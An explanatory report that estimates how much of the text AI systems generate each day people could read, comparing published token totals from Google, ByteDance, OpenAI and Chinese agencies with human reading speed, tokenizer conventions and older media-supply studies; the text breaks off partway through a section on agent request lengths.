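# How AI token output compares with the amount people can read

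## What do the two quantities measure?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, take in and produce text in small pieces called tokens. Companies that run these models, and some governments, publish how many tokens the models handle. Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) reports 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 107 trillion a day, up from 9.7 trillion a month two years earlier. Comparing token counts with the amount people can read in a day gives a rough idea of how much of the machine-written text people could look at, which matters to anyone who counts on human readers to catch an AI system's mistakes.

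The comparison is between the number of new tokens that AI systems write in a day and the number of tokens that a given group of people could read in a day. Companies rarely publish the first number, and nobody measures the second in tokens, so both have to be estimated from other figures.

### Tokens and words

A token is often a whole word, but it can also be a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed list. Developers usually build the list by byte pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text. Common words get their own entries in the list, and the tokenizer splits rare words into several tokens.

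Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, ran the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." through the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. The pieces are:

Chuck / Mang / ione / plays / the / fl / ug / el / horn / .

Cook counts nine tokens, but he leaves out "the", so the total is ten. Five words and a full stop take that many tokens mostly because the surname and the instrument are uncommon words; "trumpet" would have taken one. Spaces add little, since the usual token for a word in mid-sentence includes the space before it.

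OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, or 1.33 tokens per word, and that a token is about four characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words for 100 tokens, or 1.25 to 1.67 tokens per word. The average is low because people use the same few thousand words over and over. When Cook tokenised an American English word list, 6,015 words took one token, 37,012 took two and 26,283 took three, but the 6,015 are the most common words in the language.

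The rule is much less reliable outside English prose. Code is full of brackets, indentation, long numbers and names invented by programmers, and a tokenizer may split all of these into several pieces. It is also unclear what would count as a "word" of code. For other languages, a token list built largely from English text has few entries. Android Authority, a technology news site, found that a 17-character Vietnamese question took 13 tokens on an older ChatGPT tokenizer, while the four-character rule would predict about four.

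Tokenizers also change, so a provider's token count can rise by a third while the amount of text stays the same. Anthropic said that the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. Outside measurements were at the top of that range or above it. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* found 32 to 34 percent more tokens for equivalent text in long prompts, and 42 to 45 percent more in short ones. The software developer Simon Willison counted 7,335 tokens in one long set of instructions on the new model and 5,039 on its predecessor, a ratio of 1.46. Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 555,000 for a newer Opus model, or about 1.33 and 1.8 tokens per word.

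Some tokens are not text. Google also counts images and other media in tokens, in both input and output. An industry analyst in Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) said that making a short drama with AI can use far more tokens than drafting an article. People don't read videos, and a total that mixes media with text overstates the amount of text.

### Following one request through a model

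A model takes in input tokens and generates output tokens. Most companies report the sum of the two, called processed tokens.

A small request shows the difference. In OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for programmers, someone sends o4-mini the words "tell me a joke". The usage record lists 10 input tokens, more than four short words need, presumably because the count includes formatting that marks where a message begins and who sent it. The model then generates 148 output tokens. It uses 128 of these to reason through the problem before it answers, and the other 20 hold the answer, a ten-word joke. The person who asked sees about an eighth of the 158 tokens processed.

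Reasoning tokens count as output, including for billing, even though they may never appear on a screen. According to OpenAI's current guide to its reasoning models, a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the difficulty of the problem. OpenAI can supply a summary of these tokens but does not return their text to the customer, so a person outside the company could not read the 128 tokens behind the joke however much time they had.

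The output share is the number of output tokens divided by the number of processed tokens. It is 94 percent in the joke, but it can be much smaller. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a programmer submits the whole of *Pride and Prejudice* and asks for an analysis of its major themes. The instructions and the novel come to 188,086 tokens, the question to 21, and the answer to 393. The output share is therefore 393 out of 188,500 processed tokens, or about 0.2 percent.

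Anthropic then runs a second request with the same book. This time the novel arrives as cached tokens, which the provider has already processed and whose results it has kept for a while to reuse. When Anthropic published the example, cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, and a later edition of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists them at a twentieth for its model Claude Opus 5.5. But the usage record shows all 188,086 tokens again. Fifty such questions about the same book would add up to more than nine million processed tokens and fewer than 20,000 written ones.

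Companies report cached tokens differently. OpenAI includes them in its count of input tokens. Anthropic reports them in separate fields, so its input token field shows only the question's 21 tokens. Adding up that field alone gives a total thousands of times smaller than a total that includes the cache, for the same work. A published total therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it includes cached tokens.

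Repetition is heaviest in agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as a search engine. At each step, the surrounding software normally sends the model its instructions, its earlier steps and the results from its tools again. In an invented example, an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, writes 500 tokens at every step and gets 1,500 tokens back from a tool. After 20 steps it has written 10,000 tokens, but its input has grown at every step and adds up to 580,000, so the output share is 1.7 percent. About a sixth of that input is the agent's own earlier writing, which is counted once as output and again as input at each later step. The rest is instructions, files and tool results. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, lists repeated reading of context among the reasons demand for computing has grown.

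A count of "processed" tokens can therefore include input as well as output. Google describes tokens as units of data that its models "process", and did not split its 3.2 quadrillion figure into input and output. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, defines token volume as input plus output unless otherwise noted, and counts reasoning tokens as output.

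### The readable fraction

The two quantities meet in one ratio, the readable fraction. It is the reading capacity of a stated group of people divided by the output tokens of a day:

readable fraction = (readers × minutes per day × words per minute × tokens per word) / (processed tokens per day × output share)

The top line gives reading capacity in tokens per day. *Readers* is the number of people in the group, which could be everyone who can read or only the programmers able to judge a piece of code. *Minutes per day* is the time each of them gives to reading AI output. This is as much a choice as a measurement, because it could mean the time people actually spend or the time they could spend if they did nothing else. *Words per minute* is their reading speed, and *tokens per word* converts that speed into tokens, the unit the companies use.

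In the denominator, *processed tokens per day* is the published total, and *output share* is the fraction of those tokens that the models wrote. A result above 1 means the group could read everything the models wrote, and a result of 0.1 means it could read one token in ten.

The readable fraction depends heavily on the share of processed tokens that are output. Suppose a service processes a trillion tokens a day, and a million people each read for an hour at 238 words a minute, which comes to about 19 billion tokens. If 2 percent of the trillion is output, the models wrote 20 billion tokens and the readable fraction is 0.95. If the output share is 20 percent, the fraction drops to 0.095. Mistakenly treating the whole trillion as new text gives 0.019. Only measurements of real traffic can show what the output share is.

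The number of tokens per word must also match the tokenizer used for the published total. If a company switches from a tokenizer that averages 1.33 tokens per word to one that averages 1.8, its total rises for the same text. The number of tokens in a page that a person reads rises in the same proportion, so the fraction should not change. An analyst who still uses 1.33 to convert reading into tokens will get a fraction about a quarter too low.

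The formula divides by all output tokens, including reasoning tokens that users never see. Visible output, the tokens a person is shown, is a better divisor for judging whether people can keep up with what appears on their screens. For the joke, that would be 20 tokens instead of 148.

### One stream against one reader

The smallest comparison is between one person and one model answering one request. By a common estimate, an adult silently reads English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, which is about 317 tokens a minute, or 5.3 a second.

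The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, measures how fast models generate tokens. Its monitoring platform tests more than a hundred models on over 30 Chinese and foreign platforms, several times a day and from several places, according to *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026), an article in the Chinese economic newspaper 经济参考报. CAICT's October 2026 report found that in August Chinese models generated an average of 78 tokens a second and typical foreign models 113, according to IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026). At these speeds, one stream of output is about 15 to 21 times as fast as one reader. The Chinese average for 2025 was 38 tokens a second, about seven times the reader's speed.

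These ratios are approximate. IT之家 also reports that the same open model can run almost twice as fast on one platform as on another. The reader's 5.3 tokens a second assumes English prose and the older conversion from words to tokens, and the models do not all use the same tokenizer. At 1.8 tokens per word, the person reads 7.1 tokens a second, and the faster group is 16 times as fast as the reader instead of 21.

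This hardly matters in a chat, because the model stops after each answer until the person replies. An answer of 300 tokens arrives in about four seconds at the Chinese average speed and takes nearly a minute to read. An agent does not have to wait for a reply. If it generated text without a break for an hour at 113 tokens a second, it would produce around 305,000 words, which would take one person 21 hours to read. Providers run a great many streams at once, so the readable fraction depends far more on the number of streams and how long they run than on the speed of any one of them.

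The readable fraction also measures only how much of the output people could read, so it could be 1 even if nobody had read any of it. The calculation assumes that the text reaches people, that they know the language, that no two of them read the same page, and that they use all the time set aside for reading. In practice, a great deal of output goes straight from one program to another, and a person may skim the last paragraph of a long answer or never open it.

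Understanding and checking a text is harder than reading it. A reader can finish a page at full speed and miss an error in it, and a reviewer may have to run code, look up a reference or redo a calculation. The answer about *Pride and Prejudice* has 393 tokens and takes a little over a minute to read. But a person has to know the novel to judge whether the answer is right about its themes, and someone who has never read it would first need about ten hours to read its 188,000 tokens.

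## Who has compared machine text with human capacity before?

Most published comparisons set what AI systems write against what people write or say, not against what they read. In an early example, a post from February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day and that all people on Earth generated about 100 trillion. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* (2025) quotes the post in full. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Generating About 100 Billion Words Per Day*, Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI needed more computer chips, while the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking investors for a chip project that might cost 5 to 7 trillion dollars.

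The post does not explain either number. A hundred trillion words a day is about 12,500 for each of 8 billion people, far more than most people write, so the human total must include speech.

Altman made the comparison again in December 2025, when Kantrowitz (2025) interviewed him in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*. He supposed that "an AI company today" might generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, though OpenAI had not reported that figure, and that an average person puts out 20,000, or 160 trillion for 8 billion people. He expected a single company's models to pass the human total, and later to reach ten and then a hundred times as much. He called his numbers "horribly rough" and the comparison in some sense silly, and he noted that a fair version would count only the tokens a company's models write.

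### Thompson's estimate

Thompson (2026), an analyst who runs the website LifeArchitect, worked the comparison out in more detail. His human total starts from studies of how much people talk. One from 2007 put the average at about 16,000 spoken words a day, and a replication in 2024 with 2,197 participants lowered it to about 13,000. Thompson adds 3,000 words for typing and other writing, which brings the total back to 16,000:

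16,000 words × 1.33 tokens per word × 8.3 billion people ≈ 176 trillion tokens a day

He gives no source for the 3,000 words, and he assumes the same number for infants as for adults. Ten days earlier, in *Output per frontier AI model*, Thompson (2026) put the human total at 213 trillion tokens a day, assuming 20,000 words a day for each of 8 billion people.

He estimates the AI total from earnings calls, keynotes, executives' statements and analysts' reports. Where a company publishes only the number of tokens it processes, he counts a quarter of them as output. For Anthropic and xAI, he divides revenue by an average price per token, and for xAI he also estimates output from the number of chips. His figures imply that all AI systems wrote about 60 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025.

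Thompson then projects that every company's output will grow tenfold each year. At that rate, AI output rises from 60 trillion to the human total of 176 trillion in log₁₀(176/60) years, or 0.47 of a year. That puts the crossing in mid-June 2026, which matches the month he gives. ByteDance, the Chinese company he ranks as the largest producer, starts from 15.75 trillion and needs 1.05 years, which matches his date of January 2027 for the first single company to pass the human total.

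The human total hardly affects these dates. Using 213 trillion instead of 176 trillion moves the first crossing from June to July. The growth rate matters more. If output only tripled each year, the crossing would come in late December. Thompson calls the multiplier "a stylised projection rather than a forecast", but he considers it conservative because he puts ByteDance's recent growth at 137-fold in a year and Google's at about 50-fold. June 2026 has now passed, so the projection can be checked against newer totals.

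His reasons for the 25 percent output share are weak. He describes it as typical of chat, but elsewhere he cites estimates that chat is about 5 percent input and 95 percent output. He also compares 10 trillion generated tokens a day, a figure he takes from OpenAI's comments, with Google's 1.3 quadrillion processed tokens a month, which means he is dividing one company's supposed output by another company's total.

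### Writing against writing

About four-fifths of Thompson's human total is speech. The 3,000 written words per person come to 33 trillion tokens a day, so by his figures AI systems were already writing more than people by the end of 2025.

The investment firm ARK Invest similarly claims that AI's annual written output passed humanity's in 2025. Its chart runs from 1500 to 2030 on a logarithmic scale. In *What does it mean when humans have spent 500 years writing*, GPTProto Official, a company that sells access to AI models, reads the chart as showing human output rising from about 5 trillion to about 50 trillion words a year, and AI output passing 100 trillion by 2030. These readings do not fit the other estimates. Fifty trillion words a year is about 17 words per person per day, while Thompson's estimate is 3,000. A hundred trillion words a year is about 270 billion a day, less than three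 times what Altman claimed for OpenAI alone in early 2024. The post also describes AI's output in 2030 as about 20 times the human level, although 100 trillion is only twice 50 trillion.

Either the post misreads the chart, or ARK counts far less than everything people write, perhaps only published text. The year of the crossing is hard to interpret without a definition of writing.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) provides some direct evidence on published text. The firm Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles and listicles published from January 2020 to March 2026 from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and ran them through three programs that try to detect AI writing. The share of new articles written mainly by AI has stayed at around half since early 2025. The division between AI and human writing is blurry because many writers use AI for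 an outline or a rewrite.

Token totals, by contrast, kept rising. Google's monthly total grew from about 480 trillion in April 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion about a year later, a nearly sevenfold increase. Most of the additional tokens were probably unrelated to web articles.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, compared Google's tokens with the web archive, which by one estimate holds about 100 trillion tokens of raw text. It said Google was "generating" more than that every month, but Google's figure is for processed tokens. It also said Google could conceivably process 100 trillion tokens in a day within a year or two, and Google did so about a year later.

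| Comparison | What it divides | By what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2024 | Words OpenAI generates in a day | Words all people generate in a day | 0.001 |
| Altman, December 2025 | Tokens one company might generate in a day | Tokens all people put out in a day | 0.06 |
| Thompson, end of 2025 | Output tokens of all AI systems in a day | Human speech and writing in a day, in tokens | 0.34 |
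| ARK Invest, 2025 | Words AI writes in a year | Words people write in a year | Above 1 |
| Interconnects, April 2025 | Tokens Google processes in a month | Tokens stored in a web archive | 4.8 |
| Graphite, since early 2025 | New web articles written mainly by AI | All new web articles in the sample | About 0.5 |

None of these ratios includes the time people spend reading. Human production is also a poor substitute for reading capacity, because people can read much faster than they talk or write. At 238 words a minute, Thompson's 16,000 words take about 67 minutes to read. His human total would equal the world's reading capacity only if every person, including those who cannot read, spent 67 minutes a day reading AI text. If they spent longer, AI output could exceed human speech and writing and still be read in full, but if they spent only ten minutes, it would become too much to read long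 before it reached the human total.

### Supply and consumption before AI

Researchers who studied older media did measure consumption. In *Value and Volume of Literacy* (1978), Bormuth tried to estimate how much information people exchange in writing, its monetary value, and how both had grown over a generation. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a media scholar at MIT, included spoken media in "Tracking the Flow of Information" (*Science*, 1983). He counted the words that reached people through newspapers, television, radio, records, telephone calls, direct mail, fax and telegrams, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

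Pool estimated the number of words supplied each year and the number people consumed. *Tracking the Flow of Information into the Home* (Neuman, Park and Panek, 2012) gives his results for the United States, where supply grew by 8.8 percent a year and consumption by 3.3 percent. At those rates, supply doubles in about 8 years and consumption in about 21, and the share of the supply that people consume halves about every 13 years.

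Neuman and colleagues extended the American data to 2005. They divided the national totals by the number of households and by 365 to get average daily supply and consumption per household. They measured both in minutes instead of words, converting print at Pool's reading speed of 240 words a minute. Supply meant everything a household could have watched, heard or read that day. For broadcast television, they multiplied the number of stations in a typical market by the hours each was on the air and by the number of sets in the home. Consumption figures came from audience ratings, diaries and surveys.

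In 1960 a typical household had 82 minutes of media available for every minute it consumed. By 2005 it had 884. The share of available media that households consumed fell from about 1.2 percent to about 0.1 percent, halving every 13 years. Pool's growth rates imply the same rate of decline, but the two results are not independent because the later study builds on Pool's data.

Nearly all of the supply was broadcasting. Cable systems typically carried 110 channels in 2005, which, running all day, would supply 158,400 minutes to a single set. Reading was a small part of consumption, and newspaper reading fell from 18 minutes a day per household to 7.

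The level of the ratio is less reliable than its trend. Because supply is multiplied by the number of sets, a home with three televisions counts as having three times the supply of a home with one, though both get the same programmes. This also affects the trend, because the average number of working sets rose from 1 to 2.7. Consumption was hard to measure too. A survey that asked people to recall their day hour by hour found four minutes of radio listening per person, while the commercial ratings gave an hour and 20 minutes. Neuman and colleagues argued that such gaps matter less for a trend, and both sources showed listening falling steeply.

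Japan's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications also counted words. It estimated that 2.11 × 10¹⁶ words of information were sent through all media in fiscal 1997, including copies and repeat transmissions. This is about 460,000 words a day per person, which would take 32 hours to read. The ministry also published an "information selection multiple" that stayed between 15.5 and 18.2 from fiscal 1987 to 1997. The name suggests a ratio of available to consumed information. If so, the difference between 18 in Japan and 884 in the United States is probably due more to different definitions than to different habits. Hilbert (2012) reviewed many such counts and found that some measure supply, some consumption, and some both, often because the researchers were asking different questions.

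### Text for many readers and text for one

Some of this older work applies directly to AI output. It measures supply and consumption in the same unit, using reading speed to convert between text and time. It also limits consumption to 24 hours a day but sets no similar limit on supply. Neuman and colleagues thought that a household in 1960 could choose by habit because it had only a few stations and publications. When the ratio of supply to consumption was 884 to 1, people needed search engines and recommendation systems to choose for them. People who want to look at AI output have the same problem.

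The older ratios measure what people watched, heard or read, while the readable fraction measures what they could read. A low value for one of the older ratios may only mean that people had other things to do.

The bigger difference is who receives the text. Publishers and broadcasters offered the same material to many people, so a programme that one household ignored could still have a large audience. Most AI text goes either to the one person who asked for it or only to other software.

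Suppose that 1,000 people have access to the same 1,000 articles and each person reads ten. Each person has 100 times as many articles as they read, but each article gets ten readers on average. Now suppose that each person instead receives 1,000 private answers from a chatbot and again reads ten. The ratio is still 100 to 1, but there are now a million different texts, and 990,000 of them go unread.

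American households in 2005 each consumed about a thousandth of what they could receive, but the 113 million households did not all choose the same thousandth. With private text, other people do not read the parts that the recipient skips. The American ratio of 884 to 1 is therefore not a precedent for people being able to read only 1/884 of machine text.

Some AI text has many readers. The web articles in Graphite's sample are open to anyone, and according to Interconnects, Google probably shows the same AI-written search summary to thousands of users. A model writes such text once, so one reader who reports a mistake can help everyone else who would have seen it.

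## How many tokens do AI systems process?

No organisation publishes a worldwide count of tokens. Google reports one total for everything it runs. OpenAI and Microsoft have reported only the traffic from programmers and business customers, and two Chinese state bodies have published national totals. All of these figures appear to be counts of processed tokens.

The figures also cover different periods. Multiplying a per-minute figure by 1,440 gives tokens per day. Monthly figures convert less exactly because months differ in length. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month is 107 trillion a day in a 30-day month and 103 trillion in a 31-day month. The daily figures below use the average month of 30.4 days, which gives 105 trillion for Google.

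Mistakes are easy to make when converting monthly token counts to daily ones. Tunguz (2025), in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, cites a Microsoft figure of 50 trillion tokens processed in one month on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. That is about 1.7 trillion a day, but Tunguz treats this as a monthly figure and divides by 30 again. He concludes that Google processed 574 times as many tokens as Foundry, when the correct ratio is about 20.

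OhmyNews' *미국 '초고가 두뇌' vs. 중국 '초저가 인프라', 승자는 누구?* (2026) reports that more than 200 customers of ByteDance's cloud service each use at least a trillion tokens a day. Together they would use more than 200 trillion, which exceeds the 180 trillion that ByteDance reports for its model as a whole. The trillion is probably each customer's total use over time, not daily use, since HK01's *120萬億Token！中國AI正在「卷」死美國* (2026) describes the same kind of customer that way.

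### Google

Google's company-wide total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024 to 3.2 quadrillion in June 2026, its latest figure. In between, Tunguz quotes Google's announcements of 480 trillion in May 2025 and 980 trillion in July, and The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* covers the next announcement, in October.

A second series covers only Google's model APIs, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Google's models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarterly figures: 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then just over 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and, in October 2026, nearly 32 billion. That is a rise from 10 trillion tokens a day to 46 trillion.

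Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, describes the API series as "direct API use by our customers", and it includes only models that Google developed itself. It therefore excludes Google Search, the Gemini chatbot app and other developers' models that Google hosts.

In June 2026, Google put API traffic at about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, which is 26 percent of the company-wide total. Google's internal tools for programmers used another 3 trillion a day. If both are part of the total, about 75 trillion a day remains for Search, the Gemini app and everything else.

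The AI summaries in Google Search had 2.5 billion users a month at the time. Even if every user came back daily, 75 trillion tokens a day would be 30,000 per person, far more than anyone types into a search box and reads on the results page. Much of the total must be reasoning, media, or web pages and other material that Google's software passes to the models.

API traffic was also a little under a quarter of Google's total in October 2025. If the share was still 26 percent a year later, the 46 trillion tokens a day on the APIs would imply a company-wide total of about 177 trillion. That projection relies on only two earlier ratios, so the June figure is safer to use.

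### OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

OpenAI (2025) announced at its DevDay conference that its API handled 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day. Google's APIs were handling slightly more, about 10 trillion a day. Google's company-wide total that month was about 43 trillion a day, but that isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure, which excludes ChatGPT and its more than 800 million weekly users.

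At the next DevDay, in September 2026, Sam Altman said that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). There is only weak evidence for how many tokens OpenAI was processing by then. Ifrah's personal blog gives 15 billion a minute, or 21.6 trillion a day. That number is plausible, since Google's API traffic grew by a similar factor between late 2025 and mid-2026, but it isn't reliable enough to compare with OpenAI's own figure.

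Microsoft reported processing more than 100 trillion tokens on Foundry in the first quarter of 2025. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), puts Microsoft's total at over 500 trillion for the first half of that year. Both figures can be right only if the second quarter's total was four times the first's, so the 500 trillion may cover a longer period. More recently, Microsoft has emphasised revenue. Foundry's revenue more than tripled in the year to autumn 2026, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Estimating token volume from revenue requires an average price per token, and prices change.

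Outside analysts have had to guess Anthropic's average price per token. OhmyNews starts from an estimated annual revenue of 47 billion dollars in May 2026, about 80 percent of it from the API. The article uses that API revenue, about 103 million dollars a day, to estimate that Anthropic processes between 10 and 20 trillion tokens a day.

The range implies an average price of roughly 5 to 10 dollars per million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 had list prices of 5 dollars for input and 25 for output, but the actual average may be lower because agents use many cached tokens, which are much cheaper. If the average were 2 dollars, the same revenue would correspond to about 50 trillion tokens a day.

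### ByteDance and China

ByteDance's reported daily token use for Doubao, the model family behind its chatbot of the same name, rose from 120 billion in May 2024 to more than 180 trillion by 23 June 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*. ByteDance alone therefore reported more tokens than all of Google. HK01 gives a daily figure of 120 trillion on 2 April 2026 and says use had doubled in three months, which implies about 60 trillion a day at the start of the year.

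The National Data Administration (NDA), a Chinese government agency, has reported national totals since 2024. Its head, Liu Liehong, said that daily use rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* (Zhang, 2026) adds that no independent data was immediately available to verify these figures. TechNode reports daily use of more than 30 trillion tokens at the end of June 2025.

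The research institute CAICT put daily token use in China at about 500 trillion in June 2026, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿，是 2025 年 12 月的近 4 倍* (2026).

The table gives all of these in trillions of tokens a day. Google's company-wide figures and ByteDance's carry the date of the announcement.

| Who reports it, and what it covers | Date | Trillion tokens a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
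| Google, whole company | 2024 | 0.32 | Google |
| | May 2025 | 16 | Tunguz |
| | July 2025 | 32 | Tunguz |
| | October 2025 | 43 | The Decoder |
| | June 2026 | 105 | Google |
| Google, customers' API use of its own models | Q3 2025 | 10 | Rijo |
| | Q4 2025 | 14 | Rijo |
| | Q1 2026 | 23 | Pichai |
| | Q2 2026 | 32 | Rijo |
| | Q3 2026 | 46 | Rijo |
| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | 8.6 | OpenAI |
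| Microsoft, Foundry APIs only | March 2025 | 1.6 | Tunguz |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | May 2024 | 0.12 | 李 |
| | April 2026 | 120 | HK01 |
| | June 2026 | 180 | 李 |
| NDA, China | Early 2024 | 0.1 | Zhang |
| | June 2025 | 30 | TechNode |
| | End of 2025 | 100 | Zhang |
| | March 2026 | 140 | Zhang |
| CAICT, China | June 2026 | 500 | IT之家 |

### Media, double counting and local use

The Decoder points out that Google does not say how much of its total comes from images, audio and video. These could add a lot. HK01 reports that generating one minute of video at 720p, a modest resolution, takes more than a million tokens. A one-minute clip can therefore add as many tokens to a company's total as English text that would take one person 52 hours to read.

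This matters most for ByteDance, which runs a popular video generator called Seedance. SUFE names AI-generated video as the main driver of Doubao's volume, while OhmyNews attributes a good part of it to agents working through long tasks, but neither gives a breakdown. Chat is unlikely to explain the volume, because Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that Doubao has 382 million monthly users, and 180 trillion tokens a day would be about 470,000 for each of them.

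Adding companies' totals together can count the same tokens twice. When a business uses one company's model on another company's cloud, both companies may count the tokens. The same problem arises with telephone companies that sell AI services. China Telecom processed more than 120 trillion tokens in October 2026, or about 3.9 trillion a day, according to 杨 (2026), in *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*. If the developers of the models it used also report some of those tokens, the counts overlap. Doubao's tokens are presumably included in the Chinese national total, so the two should not be added.

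None of these figures include models that people run on their own computers, because no provider handles the requests. Pichai said in April 2026 that people had downloaded Google's open models more than 500 million times, but downloads don't measure how much people use the models. If a million computers each generated 50 tokens a second nonstop, they would produce 4.3 trillion tokens a day. That would add little to the total processed, but it would be a larger addition relative to output alone.

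### Did China's total really rise 3.6-fold in three months?

China's reported total rose 3.6-fold, from 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to about 500 trillion in June. In the three months before that, it had grown only 1.4-fold. The March figure comes from the NDA and the June figure from CAICT, so some of the increase may be due to a different way of counting.

CAICT's own baseline supports this. CAICT described the June level as nearly four times that of December 2025, which means at least 125 trillion tokens a day in December, while the NDA gave 100 trillion for the end of the year. If CAICT's count was also at least a quarter higher than the NDA's in March, it would have been at least 175 trillion, and the rise to June would be at most 2.9-fold.

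Doubao's figures are stronger evidence. Its 120 trillion tokens a day at the start of April equaled 86 percent of the latest national total at the time, but its 180 trillion in late June equaled only 36 percent. If both national totals are right and include all of Doubao's tokens, the rest of China's AI industry went from about 20 trillion tokens a day to 320 trillion in about three months, a sixteenfold rise.

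Some providers did grow very fast. Tencent said its model Hunyuan 3 had 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). But a sixteenfold rise across every company except the largest is hard to believe, especially in a year when Chinese prices roughly doubled. More likely, the March total missed much of what other companies processed, or the June total has a wider scope. Doubao's figure might also include traffic that the NDA does not count, such as traffic from customers abroad.

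Chinese token counts have disagreed before. *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the total from an NDA survey of the whole year, which works out at 58 trillion tokens a day. *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (Tang, 2026) reports that the NDA's daily figures rose from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 30 trillion in June and 100 trillion in December. Assuming a steady rise between those dates, the daily average would be about 40 trillion, so the survey probably counted more than the daily series did.

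CAICT also has a much narrower count, which covers only business use of public cloud services. 经济参考报 reports that this use came to 2,000 trillion tokens in 2025, about a tenth of the NDA's survey total, and that CAICT forecast roughly another 2,000 trillion for the first quarter of 2026 alone. The 500 trillion figure almost certainly covers more than this kind of use, although Global Times (2026) links the report with that figure to the growth of public cloud APIs. The first-quarter forecast is about 22 trillion tokens a day, so business use of public cloud services would have had to grow more than twentyfold by June to reach 500 trillion a day.

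A forecast from China Telecom's research institute does not fit the figure of 500 trillion a day either. 聯合新聞網's *大陸AI轉向代理應用 機構估Token消耗量2030年將逾3500京* (2026) reports that the institute expects China to use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026, an average of 274 trillion a day. If use stayed at 500 trillion a day from July to December without growing, it would total 92 quadrillion over those six months. That would leave 44 trillion a day for January to June, less than half of what the NDA reported for the end of 2025. Either the institute's count must be narrower than CAICT's, or its forecast is too low.

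Other mentions of the two totals do not help reconcile them. EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) reports that a Tencent executive said China averaged more than 500 trillion tokens a day by July, but he may have been repeating the published figure. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports that CAICT's deputy head was still citing 140 trillion for March in a television preview that month. In November, a yearbook released at the World Internet Conference also gave 140 trillion and credited the figure to the NDA, according to Global Times. A June figure from the NDA or a March figure from CAICT would show how much of the increase is real.

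Until then, a reasonable guess is that China's token use grew between 1.5-fold (Doubao's growth) and 2.9-fold over those three months. The doubt is mainly about the growth rate, because the 500 trillion could be a fair count even if the 140 trillion was too low.

### A floor for mid-2026

Adding CAICT's 500 trillion to Google's 105 trillion gives about 605 trillion processed tokens a day in June 2026. The two figures should overlap very little, because Google does not offer its Gemini models in mainland China. The sum leaves out OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and xAI outside China, along with smaller providers and all local use.

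The world total could be below 605 trillion, but only if CAICT's figure is too high by more than the total those other companies processed. Their documented traffic is small, at 8.6 trillion tokens a day on OpenAI's API in October 2025 and perhaps 10 to 20 trillion a day at Anthropic in May 2026. The largest undocumented part is ChatGPT, which had around a billion weekly users and is not included in OpenAI's API figure.

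Readers who do not trust the Chinese total can add the figures the two companies reported for the same month. Doubao's 180 trillion tokens a day and Google's 105 trillion make 285 trillion, a little under half of 605 trillion. Both 285 trillion and 605 trillion are lower bounds on the tokens of every kind, including images and video, that AI systems process each day.

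## How much of that is new text, and how much is shown to people?

Only a small part of these totals is new text written by a model. Output can make up more than 80 percent of the tokens in a short chat and less than half a percent in a long programming job. Agents account for most of the difference.

### Ten steps of an agent's work

An agent's requests grow with every step because the model keeps no memory of the job between them. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, write the length of the Nth request in a form equivalent to this:

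length = S + (p₁ + o₁) + (p₂ + o₂) + … + (pₙ₋₁ + oₙ₋₁) + pₙ

S is the fixed instructions, including descriptions of the tools the agent can use. Each p is new material from outside the model, such as a user's question or a tool result, and each o is the model's reply.

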